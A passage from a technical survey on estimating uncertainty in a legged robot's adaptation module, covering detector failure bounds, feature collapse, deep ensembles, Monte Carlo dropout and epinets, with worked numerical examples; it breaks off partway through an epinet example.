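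### A response that is too weak

A model can be wrong even about inputs close to its training data. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a dynamics model on images of a simulated vehicle moving at constant speed past an obstacle. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and a control input, such as a steering command. The training data left out collisions, so near the obstacle they contained only the few steering commands that avoid it. From this the model learned that steering has little effect there, although steering has the same effect everywhere in the simulator.

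The researchers then altered the demonstrated commands by increasing amounts. Their nearest-neighbour detector measures how far a predicted state lies from predictions for the training data. Its average score stayed below the threshold throughout, because the predictions barely changed.

Their Proposition 1 gives conditions under which this must happen. Fix an observation o, and let z be its encoding. Let u* be a control from the demonstrations and u another control at distance d = ‖u − u*‖. Write H(u) for the encoding of what the robot would really observe next, and F(u) for the model's prediction, in the same coordinates. The detector computes a score s(F(u)) from the prediction alone and accepts the input if the score is at most a threshold τ. Suppose that for every permitted control with d < r,

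$$\|H(u)-H(u^*)\| \ge m\,d, \qquad \|F(u)-F(u^*)\| \le L_F\,d, \qquad m > L_F \ge 0$$

Then the detector accepts every permitted control in the band

$$\frac{E+\varepsilon_0}{m-L_F} \;<\; d \;\le\; \min\left\{r,\ \frac{\gamma}{K L_F}\right\}$$

even though the prediction error ‖H(u) − F(u)‖ is greater than E. The remaining symbols, with values for a worked example, are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
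|---|---|---|
| m | Least real change in the outcome per unit of control change | 1 |
| L_F | Greatest change in the prediction per unit of control change | 0.2 |
| K | Greatest change in the score per unit change in the prediction | 1 |
| ε₀ | Prediction error at the demonstrated control u* | 0.05 |
| E | Error that counts as large | 0.5 |
| γ | Acceptance margin, τ − s(F(u*)) | 0.2 |
| r | Distance within which the bounds m and L_F hold | 2 |

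Moving the control by d moves the prediction by at most 0.2d, which raises the score by at most 0.2d. The margin is 0.2, so the detector accepts every deviation up to d = 1. The real outcome moves by at least d, so the error is at least d − 0.2d − 0.05, which exceeds 0.5 once d is above 0.55/0.8 = 0.6875. The detector therefore accepts all deviations between about 0.69 and 1.0, even though the error exceeds 0.5. For example, at d = 0.9 the error is at least 0.67, but the score has risen by at most 0.18.

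K = 1 is realistic because it is the value for the nearest-neighbour score, where moving a point changes its distance to any other point by at most the distance moved. The result depends strongly on L_F. With L_F = 0.1 the band stretches from 0.61 to 2, and with L_F = 0.3 it is empty. The detector may still fail when the band is empty, because the conditions are sufficient for failure but not necessary. Making the model more accurate at u* does not help. With ε₀ = 0 the band starts slightly earlier, at 0.625, because no initial error remains to cancel part of the later one.

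A detector that also takes the control as a direct input is less likely to accept a wrong estimate. If its score can change by K_u per unit of control change with the prediction held fixed, the proposition guarantees acceptance only up to γ/(K_u + K L_F). With K_u = 0.3, this limit drops to 0.4 and the band disappears. Ensemble disagreement depends on several predictions, so it needs its own bounds, but members that share the same weak response can also agree on the same error.

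As a remedy, Yu and colleagues add a training penalty that applies when the model's response to the control falls below a target in regions where data are plentiful. The penalty raised success rates in simulation and on a physical robot. It makes unfamiliar controls easier to detect but does not guarantee accurate predictions for them.

Proposition 1 concerns the control inputs of a dynamics model, so applying it to changes of context in an adaptation module is an inference by analogy. The analogy is appealing because, in the payload example, the ideal estimate rises only from 2.60 to 2.96 kg as the load rises from 3 to 9 kg, an average of 0.06 kg per kilogram of load. A detector that only compared this estimate with those seen in training would accept the 9 kg crate. But context affects the module only through the history, so a more responsive network would not help on a slippery floor before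 a foot slips.

### Features that training has no reason to keep

If an adaptation module maps a history of 192 joint angles to a latent of eight numbers, the history can change slightly in at least 184 independent directions without changing the latent, to a first approximation. This is mostly desirable, since the estimated payload should not depend on which foot is in the air. But the change that makes a history unfamiliar may also lie in one of these directions, in which case the module could produce nearly the same estimate as it would for a familiar history.

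*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse, a term it credits to van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020), as occurring when a network maps out-of-distribution inputs into regions of feature space that in-distribution inputs occupy. Features here are the activations of a hidden layer. If two histories have the same features, everything computed from those features is also the same, including any variance. Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. In a toy example in *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), networks with and without collapse classified equally well.

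Several modules might still disagree if each were insensitive to different directions in the input. For example, a linear module outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. If some combination of those inputs never varied in simulation, the loss does not constrain the weight on that combination, so each module keeps its random starting value and the modules disagree as soon as the combination changes. But weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks the unused weight to zero in every module, so none of them responds to the change and their disagreement does not rise.

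Deep networks show a similar dependence on weight decay. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, trained networks on data from simulated robots to predict two or three action values from the robot's state. On the training data, the features of the 256-unit last hidden layer shrank to a subspace with as many dimensions as there were action values. A small amount of weight decay was enough to cause this, and it did not happen without weight decay. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same in several layers below the last, where the weights also lined up with the surviving features.

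Even when the training features collapse in this way, an unfamiliar history may still produce features outside the surviving subspace. Weights that line up with that subspace will then mostly discard the outside part, much as in the image networks of Kang and colleagues. A detector that reads the features before those weights act could measure the outside part, but one that reads only the latent could not.

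### Networks that preserve distance

One response to feature collapse is to train the network so that different inputs keep different features. For any two inputs, the features h should satisfy

$$L_1\,\|x_1 - x_2\| \;\le\; \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

with L₁ above zero. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains the two sides: the upper bound keeps the features from overreacting to meaningless changes, and the lower bound prevents collapse. A single network can then use distance from the training data as its measure of epistemic uncertainty.

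Two methods from 2020 made this approach well known. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), by van Amersfoort and colleagues, measures how far an input's features are from a learned centre for each class, and encourages the two bounds with a training penalty. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), by Liu and colleagues, passes the features to an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the data. SNGP obtains the bounds from its architecture, in which each layer adds a correction g(x) to its input x. A limit on the weights keeps the distance between the corrections for any two inputs to at most α times the distance between the inputs, where α is below 1. Each layer therefore multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α.

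This guarantee weakens with depth. With α = 0.5, ten layers are guaranteed to preserve only 0.5¹⁰ of the original distance, about a thousandth, though they may preserve much more in practice. In addition, no continuous function can map an adaptation module's 192 freely varying inputs to eight numbers and keep all the inputs distinct, so an engineer would have to attach the distance measure to a wide hidden layer instead of the eight-number latent.

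Later papers disagree about how well the bounds prevent collapse. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that the bounds reduce collapse, but that most of the benefit comes from adding each layer's input to its output. An alternative, training the network to reconstruct its input from the features, left some features completely collapsed. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that a small L₂ bunches the features around their mean and so makes collapse worse. This objection seems incomplete, since dividing every feature by ten makes L₂ ten times smaller without losing any information. The size of L₁ relative to L₂ matters more. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds both constants into the network. In its tests,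 this shrank the region where DUQ was certain so that it fit the training data more closely.

Preserving all the variation in the input can also cause errors. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, a network trained on handwritten digits did worse on coloured digits when its architecture forced it to encode colour, which is irrelevant to identifying the digit. Robot histories also contain a lot of irrelevant variation. Half a step later, a walking robot has very different joint angles but the same load, while a crate 6 kg too heavy may change each angle by only a few degrees. A network that preserved distances between raw histories could therefore place the 9 kg crate closer to the training data than an ordinary step at an unusual moment.

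## How ensembles and dropout measure disagreement, and what they cannot see

A detector that relies on disagreement needs several estimates of the payload from the same history. An engineer can train several adaptation modules (an ensemble) or run one module many times with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). Both methods are easy to add, but they compare the estimates only with each other, not with the true payload, so an error common to all the estimates does not appear in their variance.

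### Building an ensemble of modules

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. For an adaptation module, their recipe becomes:

1. Train the teacher policy and the encoder f once, then keep f fixed.
2. Create M modules with the same layers but different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend M = 5.
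3. Let the simulated robot walk on the average of the M estimates, and store each history with its true latent.
4. Train every module on all the stored pairs, each in its own random order. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop improving.
5. On the real robot, run all M modules on the current history, pass their mean to the policy and compute their disagreement, summed over the entries of the latent.

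The modules must share one encoder. With separate encoders, the same payload would have a different latent in each module, so the modules would disagree about every crate even if all of them were right.

Training several modules instead of one adds computation to the second stage. Reinforcement learning, usually the slow part, still happens only once, and the modules can all train on the same simulated walks. At ten updates a second, five modules need 50 forward passes a second, which can run in parallel.

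A variance computed from five outputs is imprecise. If the members' outputs behave like draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of a variance computed from M members is √(2/(M − 1)) times the true variance, or 71% of it for five members and 47% for ten. The error doesn't average out as the robot walks, because the same five modules process every history.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also gave each network a variance head. In a test with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, a learned variance measured uncertainty better than the spread of networks trained on squared error alone. The standard adaptation module is trained on squared error, so an ensemble of these modules gives only the spread. The lack of a variance head matters less for detecting unfamiliar histories, because a variance head has no training signal on them.

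The recipe also has an optional step that smooths each network's predictions by training it on slightly altered inputs with unchanged targets. This step is probably best left out of an adaptation module, because it could teach every network to ignore small changes in joint angle, which may be the only sign of an overweight crate.

### Why members differ, and why they share errors

Google PAIR's interactive explainer *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* (2023) uses image classifiers to show how separately trained networks come to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. It also shows that the pattern of disagreement depends heavily on the architecture.

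Much of the disagreement between ensemble members comes from their starting weights. These can survive training in directions that never varied in simulation, unless weight decay removes them. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows that if the starting weights have standard deviation α, the disagreement in such a direction is proportional to α². A Bayesian calculation with prior standard deviation τ would give τ² instead, so the ensemble's figure is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, it is a hundred times too small.

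Engineers usually choose α to make training run smoothly, not to express a belief about payloads. Comparing the disagreement with its values on familiar histories doesn't correct the error, because those values come from directions that training covered, while α sets the disagreement in directions that training did not change.

Shuffling the data adds a little more variation, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that shuffling and random starting weights together were enough for good performance. Bootstrapping, another common source of variation, trains each member on N examples drawn with replacement from the original N. The chance that a given example is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%, so each member is trained on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bootstrapping made the results worse in their experiments. For an adaptation module, it would also add little diversity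 on unfamiliar inputs, where diversity is most needed, because every resample of crates from −1 to 3 kg contains only crates in that range.

Ensemble members make the same errors partly because they share a training range and a loss. Under squared error, the ideal estimate for a reading of 9 kg is 2.96 kg, as calculated earlier, so five perfectly trained modules would all output 2.96 kg and their disagreement would be zero. Better training can therefore make an ensemble worse at detecting errors. Members also share an architecture, so they extrapolate in the same way, and they share any mistakes in the simulator that produced their data.

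These common causes can even make disagreement fall as inputs become less familiar. In Yu and colleagues' simulated vehicle experiment, disagreement among an ensemble of dynamics models fell over part of the range as the steering command moved further from the demonstrated one.

Mathematical results about ensembles often assume that the model can be right. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), for example, assumes that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities, and that this setting generated the training data. An adaptation module might satisfy this assumption for payloads up to 3 kg, but the assumption would still not determine what the module should output for the history of a 9 kg crate, because the training data contain no such histories.

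### The error that disagreement leaves out

A short piece of algebra shows how much of the error an ensemble can reveal. Let z be the true value, μ_m the estimate of member m and μ̄ the mean estimate. Write each member's error as its distance from the mean estimate plus the mean's distance from the truth:

$$\mu_m - z = (\mu_m - \bar\mu) + (\bar\mu - z)$$

Now square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is 2(μ̄ − z) times the average of μ_m − μ̄. That average is zero, because deviations from a mean always cancel, which leaves

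$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - z)^2}_{\text{members' average squared error}} \;=\; \underbrace{(\bar\mu - z)^2}_{\text{squared error of the mean}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Only the disagreement is measurable on a robot, since the other two terms require the true payload. The following figures are constructed, not measured.

| | Familiar crate | Novel crate |
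|---|---|---|
| True payload (kg) | 2 | 9 |
| Five estimates (kg) | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1, 3.0 |
| Mean estimate (kg) | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Disagreement (kg²) | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Squared error of the mean (kg²) | 0 | 36 |
| Members' average squared error (kg²) | 0.004 | 36.004 |

The mean estimate is exactly right for one of these two crates and 6 kg too low for the other, but no threshold on disagreement can separate them.

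Neither term on the right of the identity can be negative, so the members' average squared error is at least as large as their disagreement. Low disagreement, however, puts no upper limit on the error. If five modules disagree by 2 kg², some of them must be wrong, but their mean, which the policy uses, may still be right. For example, the estimates could be 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 kg when the true payload is 9 kg.

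Suppose the error of each of an ensemble's M members consists of a shared part b and an independent part with variance s². On average, the disagreement is s²(1 − 1/M), and the squared error of the mean is b² + s²/M. If b is zero, the disagreement of five members is on average four times the squared error of their mean, so it gives a fair idea of how wrong the mean could be. For the novel crate in the table, the disagreement is only one nine-thousandth of that squared error. Adding members would give a more precise estimate of s² but no information about b, because the disagreement doesn't depend on b.

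### Random prior functions

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a source of disagreement that training could not remove. They give each member a second network p_k with random weights that never change. The member's output is the sum of the two networks:

$$\mu_k(h) = \phi_k(h) + \beta\, p_k(h)$$

Training adjusts only φ_k, so that the sum fits the data. On familiar histories, φ_k learns to cancel the random part, and the members agree. Where data are lacking, training does not make φ_k cancel the random part, so each member can keep its own arbitrary contribution. The number β sets the size of these contributions.

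This solves the problem with weight decay, which can leave an ordinary ensemble in full agreement about any combination u of the history's entries that was zero throughout training. If the five members have fixed random weights on u of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, −0.4 and 0 (again constructed numbers), their estimates at u = 2 shift by 0.6, −0.2, 0.4, −0.8 and 0 kg. The disagreement is then 0.24 kg², sixty times the 0.004 kg² in the table.

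For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove the stronger result that each ensemble member is an exact draw from the Bayesian posterior if it also trains on targets with fresh noise added and the weight decay has the right strength. They present this result as a sanity check, and deep networks have no such guarantee.

Bootstrapping alone cannot do this, because it only resamples the existing data. If every reward an agent has received is zero, every resample contains only zeros, and all members may learn to predict zero everywhere. Osband and colleagues compared these approaches on a chain task, in which the agent must move right at every step, with a small penalty each time, to reach a single reward. Random exploration needs roughly twice as many attempts for each added step. Bootstrapped ensembles of 20 networks performed well on long chains only with the added random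 functions. Pulling each network's weights back towards their random starting values helped much less. The experiment shows that the random functions keep agents exploring unseen states. This is related to detecting unfamiliar histories, but exploration has no false alarm rate to check.

The method may also work less well for the 9 kg crate than for the unused combination u. ReLU networks are nearly linear outside their training data. If the random function p_k is also nearly linear between the familiar histories and the 9 kg history, φ_k, which learned to cancel p_k within the training range, will continue to cancel it outside. Members then disagree only to the extent that their random functions curve, and these may not curve much before the 9 kg history, which may not be far beyond the edge of the training data. A larger or more wiggly random function would help, but it would also be harder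 to cancel on familiar histories, and whatever φ_k fails to cancel raises both the disagreement there and the detection threshold.

Forced diversity doesn't improve the estimate either. If it changed the five estimates for the novel crate to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kg, the disagreement would rise to 2 kg² and set off an alarm, but the mean would still be 3 kg.

### Whether larger networks disagree less

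Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reports that disagreement between ensemble members can almost vanish as models grow. In the simplest case, each member is itself the average of n separately trained networks, and the expected disagreement between members is s²/n, where s² is the variance between single networks. Kirsch fitted a sine curve from four data points with ten such members. As the number of networks in each member grew from 1 to 64, the disagreement between members shrank towards zero, even far from the data, where there was no reason to expect the predictions to be right.

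Kirsch hypothesizes that one wide network works like such a group, because each layer adds up the outputs of many units. In a test on handwritten digits, ensembles of ten networks disagreed less as the networks became wider, both on digits and on pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data. However, the AUC for telling clothing from digits rose slightly. Detection depends on the ranking of the scores, so it does not get worse if disagreement shrinks by the same factor on familiar and novel inputs. The outcome seems to depend on the data. Kirsch cites an earlier study by Fellaji and Pennerath in which wider networks of the same kind became significantly worse at detection after training on small colour photographs.

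If wide networks average away their internal differences, those differences should be recoverable. Kirsch trained ten masks on a single wide digit network, each keeping a different part of its weights, so that the ten parts differed as much as possible while still classifying the training digits well. The parts disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks. An engineer could apply the same method to an existing adaptation module and train only the masks. The gain in detection is uncertain, because the ten parts together did not match the original network at detection when both used the entropy of their predictions as the score. Kirsch notes that the recovery is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove it.

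Factors other than size can also reduce disagreement. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found very low disagreement in ensembles of ordinary-sized graph neural networks. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, which the paper connects to how these networks smooth information across neighbouring nodes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* argues more generally that disagreement collapses whenever the training objective completely determines the predictor, even if the data leave real doubt about the right answer. An adaptation module trained to convergence with weight decay may come close to this, although early stopping would preserve some of the differences between the members' starting weights.

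Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied simplified networks in which only the output weights are trained. They proved that if each ensemble member has more weights than it needs to fit the data, the average of infinitely many members is the same function as one infinitely wide network. Their result concerns accuracy, but it also suggests that each member's distance from the average is its distance from what a much larger network would predict after training on the same data. For the 9 kg crate, that larger network's training data would also lack heavy crates.

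*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It splits the reducible part of a model's loss into a visible portion, which appears as disagreement, and an invisible portion, which does not. Disagreement was proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ lay between about 0.08 and 0.20, so it fell by only 17 to 37% when models were ten times as large. The invisible portion fell faster, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of the reducible loss. A complete collapse would have produced the opposite trend. However, a falling average loss on text gives no assurance about inputs far from the training data.

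One alternative is to sample many weight settings from the Bayesian posterior instead of training a few networks to their best fit. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that sampling captured uncertainty that an ordinary ensemble missed, because in a large network continuous families of weights fit the data equally well. Sampling takes more computation, and every sampled network is still fitted to data from the same training range. The experiments used images, graphs and text, so they don't yet show whether five ordinary adaptation modules disagree enough. An engineer would have to measure this on held-out contexts.

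### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step it sets random units to zero, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one unit. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on and using the variation in the output as a measure of uncertainty.

For an adaptation module, an engineer adds dropout to the hidden layers and trains one module on the usual squared error with weight decay. On the robot, the module processes each history T times, dropping a new random set of units each time. The policy receives the mean of the T outputs, and the detector receives their variance. Gal and Ghahramani also add a noise term to the variance, but it is the same for every history, so it does not affect detection.

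Gal and Ghahramani justify the method as approximate Bayesian inference. Full Bayesian inference would replace the trained weights with a posterior distribution over all possible weights, which is too complex to compute. Dropout substitutes a much simpler distribution, in which the weights leaving each unit are either all at their learned values or all zero. They show that training with dropout and weight decay approximately minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this simple distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model built from layers of Gaussian processes. Each pass with random units switched off therefore uses weights sampled from the approximate posterior. However, even the best approximation within such a restricted family may be poor.

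Lakshminarayanan and colleagues prefer to describe dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights. They find this more plausible than approximate Bayesian inference when an engineer fixes the dropout rate in advance, because a sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data. If dropout is an ensemble, the error identity applies to the T passes as it does to separate modules.

Dropout saves training time but needs more passes at run time. The table assumes ten updates a second.

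| Method | Networks to train | Forward passes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Standard module | 1 | 10 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Ensemble of 5 with random prior functions | 5 (plus 5 fixed) | 100 |
| Dropout with 30 passes | 1 | 300 |

The passes can run at the same time if the robot's computer has the capacity. Brach, Sick and Dürr (2020), in *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation*, replace sampling with a single pass that calculates how the mean and variance change from layer to layer, ignoring correlations between units. On nine regression datasets, their method took 0.04 to 0.05 seconds, compared with 2 to 31 seconds for 10,000 sampled passes, and was similarly accurate.

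### What one dropout layer's variance measures

The variance has a simple formula if dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, just before a linear output. Let a_i(h) be the activation of unit i, w_i its output weight and b a constant. Let p be the probability of dropping a unit (Gal and Ghahramani use the letter for the probability of keeping it). The random variable m_i is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average output unchanged, so one pass produces

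$$\tilde\mu(h) = b + \sum_i \frac{m_i}{1-p}\, w_i\, a_i(h)$$

Only the m_i are random. Each has variance p(1 − p), and a constant multiplier enters a variance squared. Because the units drop out independently, their variances add:

$$\text{Var}[\tilde\mu(h)] = \sum_i \frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2}\, w_i^2 a_i(h)^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i \big(w_i a_i(h)\big)^2$$

The formula adds up the squared contributions of the units, so a history that excites the units more strongly gets a larger variance. It does not measure how far the history is from the training data.

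Suppose p = 0.2, which makes the factor in front 0.25, and b is 1 kg, the average training payload. If a familiar 2 kg crate produces contributions of 0.8, 0.6, −0.6 and 0.2 kg from four units, the estimate is 2.0 kg, the squares add up to 1.40 kg², and the variance is 0.35 kg². If a 9 kg crate produces an unfamiliar history that excites every unit half as strongly, the contributions are 0.4, 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1 kg, the estimate is 1.5 kg, and the variance is 0.0875 kg². The error is 7.5 kg for the unfamiliar crate and zero for the familiar one, yet the unfamiliar crate's variance is a quarter as large.

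These numbers are also constructed, but the pattern is plausible because it matches the weakening signals that Kang and colleagues found in image and text networks. In other networks, an unfamiliar input may activate the units more strongly and so raise the variance. When Gal and Ghahramani tested dropout by extrapolating a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the width of the uncertainty band depended heavily on the type of unit. With ReLU units, the prediction far from the data was poor, but the band around it was wide. The band was so narrow with tanh units, whose activations cannot exceed 1 in size, that they drew it at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

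Training does give some reason to expect a lower variance on familiar histories. Averaged over the random choice of units, the squared error on a training example is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde\mu(h) - z)^2\big] = \big(\mu(h) - z\big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i \big(w_i a_i(h)\big)^2$$

where μ(h) is the average output. The last term is the dropout variance itself, so training reduces it wherever there are data. On unfamiliar histories nothing pushes the variance down, but nothing pushes it up either.

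Dropout is also more vulnerable to feature collapse than an ensemble, because all its passes use the same learned weights. If the layers before the first dropout layer discard what is unfamiliar about the 9 kg history, extra passes cannot recover it.

### More data, and gaps between data

Ian Osband warned of "the dangers of dropout" in the title of a 2016 paper. In 2018, he and his colleagues illustrated the problem by proving that duplicating every example in the training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. This happens because the training loss is an average over examples, and copying all of them doesn't change the average. Dropout therefore can't distinguish one observation of a fact from a million.

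A single unit shows the effect. Suppose its activation is always 1, the output has no constant term, and the target is always 3 kg. With a dropout rate of p = 0.2, training minimises (w − 3)² + 0.25w², which gives w = 2.4 and a variance of 0.25 × 2.4² = 1.44 kg². Both values are the same with ten training examples or ten million, even though the target never varies. An adaptation module can have practically unlimited simulated data, but some variance remains on familiar histories, and this raises the variance threshold that a novel history has to exceed.

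One reply is to tune the dropout rate on the data. In the single-unit example, lowering p to 0.01 cuts the variance to 0.09 kg². In 2017, Gal, Hron and Kendall introduced concrete dropout, which learns the rate during training. Osband and colleagues accept that it improves the approximation as data accumulate, but point out that it doesn't guarantee how fast it converges or how far the result is from exact Bayesian inference.

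Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that Gal's theory requires the weight decay to shrink as the dataset grows, so a fair test would not hold it fixed. That is correct, but the single-unit example has no weight decay and its variance still doesn't shrink, so the dropout rate has to change as well for the variance to shrink with more data.

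Foong and colleagues also found a limit that holds at any dropout rate. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no dropout on the inputs, the dropout variance is a convex function of the input, so on a straight line between two inputs it can never rise above the larger of the two end values. Each activation is zero on one side of a boundary and rises linearly on the other, so its square is convex. By the formula for one dropout layer, the variance is a sum of such curves, which is also convex.

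The earlier module was trained on payloads of −1 to 3 kg and 15 to 19 kg, with the reading as its only input. A reading of 9 kg is halfway between 3 and 15 kg, so by convexity the variance there is at most the average of the variances at 3 and 15 kg. If the module is confident at both of those readings, it must also be confident at 9 kg, where it has no training data.

With a single training range of −1 to 3 kg, the 9 kg crate lies outside the data instead of between them, and convexity may help. If the variance is 0.10 kg² at a reading of 1 kg and 0.14 kg² at 3 kg, it must keep rising at least as steeply, to at least 0.26 kg² at 9 kg. If the variance falls towards the edge of the range, convexity does not guarantee that it will be higher at 9 kg.

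A history of 192 numbers is less likely to lie neatly between two groups of training histories than a single reading is to lie between two groups of readings. Foong and colleagues make this point about high-dimensional data, but they also found problems on ship propulsion data with 14 inputs. Choosing new training examples by dropout variance gave a shallow network an error of 0.69 on that data, compared with 0.22 for choosing them at random.

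Adding layers removes the limit in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that a dropout network with two hidden layers can come as close as desired to any continuous mean and variance over a bounded region, but they don't prove that training finds the weights to do so. In their experiments with up to four hidden layers, the standard deviation between two clusters of data was often ten times smaller than in the infinitely wide Bayesian network they used as a reference. Near the data it was somewhat too large, and adding layers did not help.

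They also started some deep networks from weights that gave suitably high variance between the clusters. Further training on the standard objective removed that variance, which suggests that the objective is at least partly responsible for the low variance. If an engineer knows of such a gap between training contexts, simulating payloads inside the gap is safer than adding layers and relying on dropout to flag it.

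## How epistemic heads produce a variance, and when it collapses

An epistemic head is a small output part added to a single adaptation module to produce a variance. It takes less computation than an ensemble, which requires several trained modules, or dropout, which requires many passes through one. GRAM uses an epinet, which feeds random numbers into the added part and measures how much the estimate changes. Evidential regression and variance heads output a variance directly, without random input.

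### GRAM's epinet

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, introduced the epinet as a small network that an engineer can attach to any conventional network, even one that is already trained. In the adaptation module of Queeney and colleagues, the estimate becomes

$$\phi(h,\xi) = \phi_{\text{base}}(h) + \phi_{\text{epi}}(\tilde h,\xi), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_m)$$

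Here ξ is a vector of m random numbers, and h̃ is the history joined to the activations of the base network's last hidden layer. On the robot, the base network processes the history once and the epinet processes it N times, each time with a different ξ. Every draw gives a complete latent estimate. The mean and variance, computed separately for each entry of the latent, are

$$\hat\mu(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(h,\xi^{(i)}), \qquad \hat\sigma^2(h) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\phi(h,\xi^{(i)}) - \hat\mu(h)\big)^2$$

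GRAM adds up the variances of the latent's eight entries and uses the total to determine how much to rely on the estimate. It uses m = 8 random dimensions and N = 8 samples. The epinet has two hidden layers of 16 units each, while the base network has layers of 512, 256 and 128 units.

The variance takes less than half as much computation as running a second module. The input is 16 time steps of 30 sensor readings and 12 joint targets, or 672 numbers. With an input of that size, the base network has about 509,000 weights, and eight draws from the epinet take about 227,000 multiplications.

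Eight draws give only a rough estimate of the variance, though. By the formula given earlier for ensembles, the standard error for one latent entry is 53% of the true variance. If the module draws new random vectors at every time step, this error averages out as the robot walks, which is an advantage over an ensemble of five fixed members.

Queeney and colleagues published GRAM in a journal in 2026, but the first version of their paper, from December 2024, shows more of what is inside the epinet. There Queeney and colleagues write

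$$\phi_{\text{epi}}(\tilde h,\xi) = \big(\eta^{L}(\tilde h,\xi) - \eta^{P}(\tilde h,\xi)\big)^{\top}\xi$$

η^L and η^P are small networks with the same layers. Each outputs an 8 × 8 table of numbers, with a row for each random dimension and a column for each latent entry. Training adjusts η^L, but the prior network η^P keeps its random weights, as in the random prior functions described earlier for ensembles. GRAM subtracts the prior and Osband and colleagues add it, which makes no practical difference.

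The total variance is approximately the sum of the squares of the 64 entries in η^L − η^P. It would be exactly that sum if the two tables did not depend on ξ. The variance is zero when the trainable table matches the fixed one, and it grows as they move apart.

### What the loss leaves open

GRAM trains the module on the usual squared error, averaged over random draws. Every draw has the same target, the true latent z. For a single history, the loss splits in the same way as the error of an ensemble:

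$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\,\|z - \phi(h,\xi)\|^2 = \|z - \mu(h)\|^2 + \sum_{j}\text{Var}_\xi\big[\phi_j(h,\xi)\big]$$

where μ(h) is the average over all possible draws. The last term is the head's own variance. Training therefore reduces the variance on every familiar history, and the lowest possible loss has a variance of zero there.

A head with zero variance on every history, familiar or not, reaches the same minimum loss as one that still varies on a 9 kg crate. GRAM's epinet could reach zero variance exactly, because η^L and η^P have the same layers and η^L would only need to learn the same weights as η^P.

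The variance on novel histories therefore comes from the fixed random prior and whatever training has left of the starting weights of η^L. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), which uses epinets to help an agent explore, likewise describes the prior in its epinet as a source of initial variation between random inputs. The head works as intended if gradient descent cancels this variation only where there are data. Whether it also cancels the variation elsewhere depends on the shape of the networks and the length of training.

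The split also shows that the epinet, like an ensemble, ignores belief width.

For regression, Osband and colleagues analyse a slightly different loss, in which the draws do not all share one target. Each training example i keeps its own random unit vector c_i, and the loss is

$$\big(\phi(h_i,\xi) - z_i - \sigma\, c_i^{\top}\xi\big)^2$$

plus weight decay. A draw ξ thus fits targets that are shifted by noise of its own, much as an ensemble member does when it trains on targets with fresh noise. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses epinets to estimate future rewards from recorded data, keeps both the fixed prior and the shifted targets. GRAM leaves out the shifts. This seems defensible, since the simulator supplies exact latents and nearly unlimited data, and the effect of independent noise shrinks as examples accumulate. But it leaves the prior and the starting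 weights as the only sources of variance.

### A new direction and a new value

A linear epinet with one random number ξ shows what survives training. Suppose the history contains two features. The feature a is the payload reading in kilograms, and b is the difference in load between the robot's left and right legs, also in kilograms. All simulated crates sit exactly in the middle of the back, so b is always 0 in training. The epinet is

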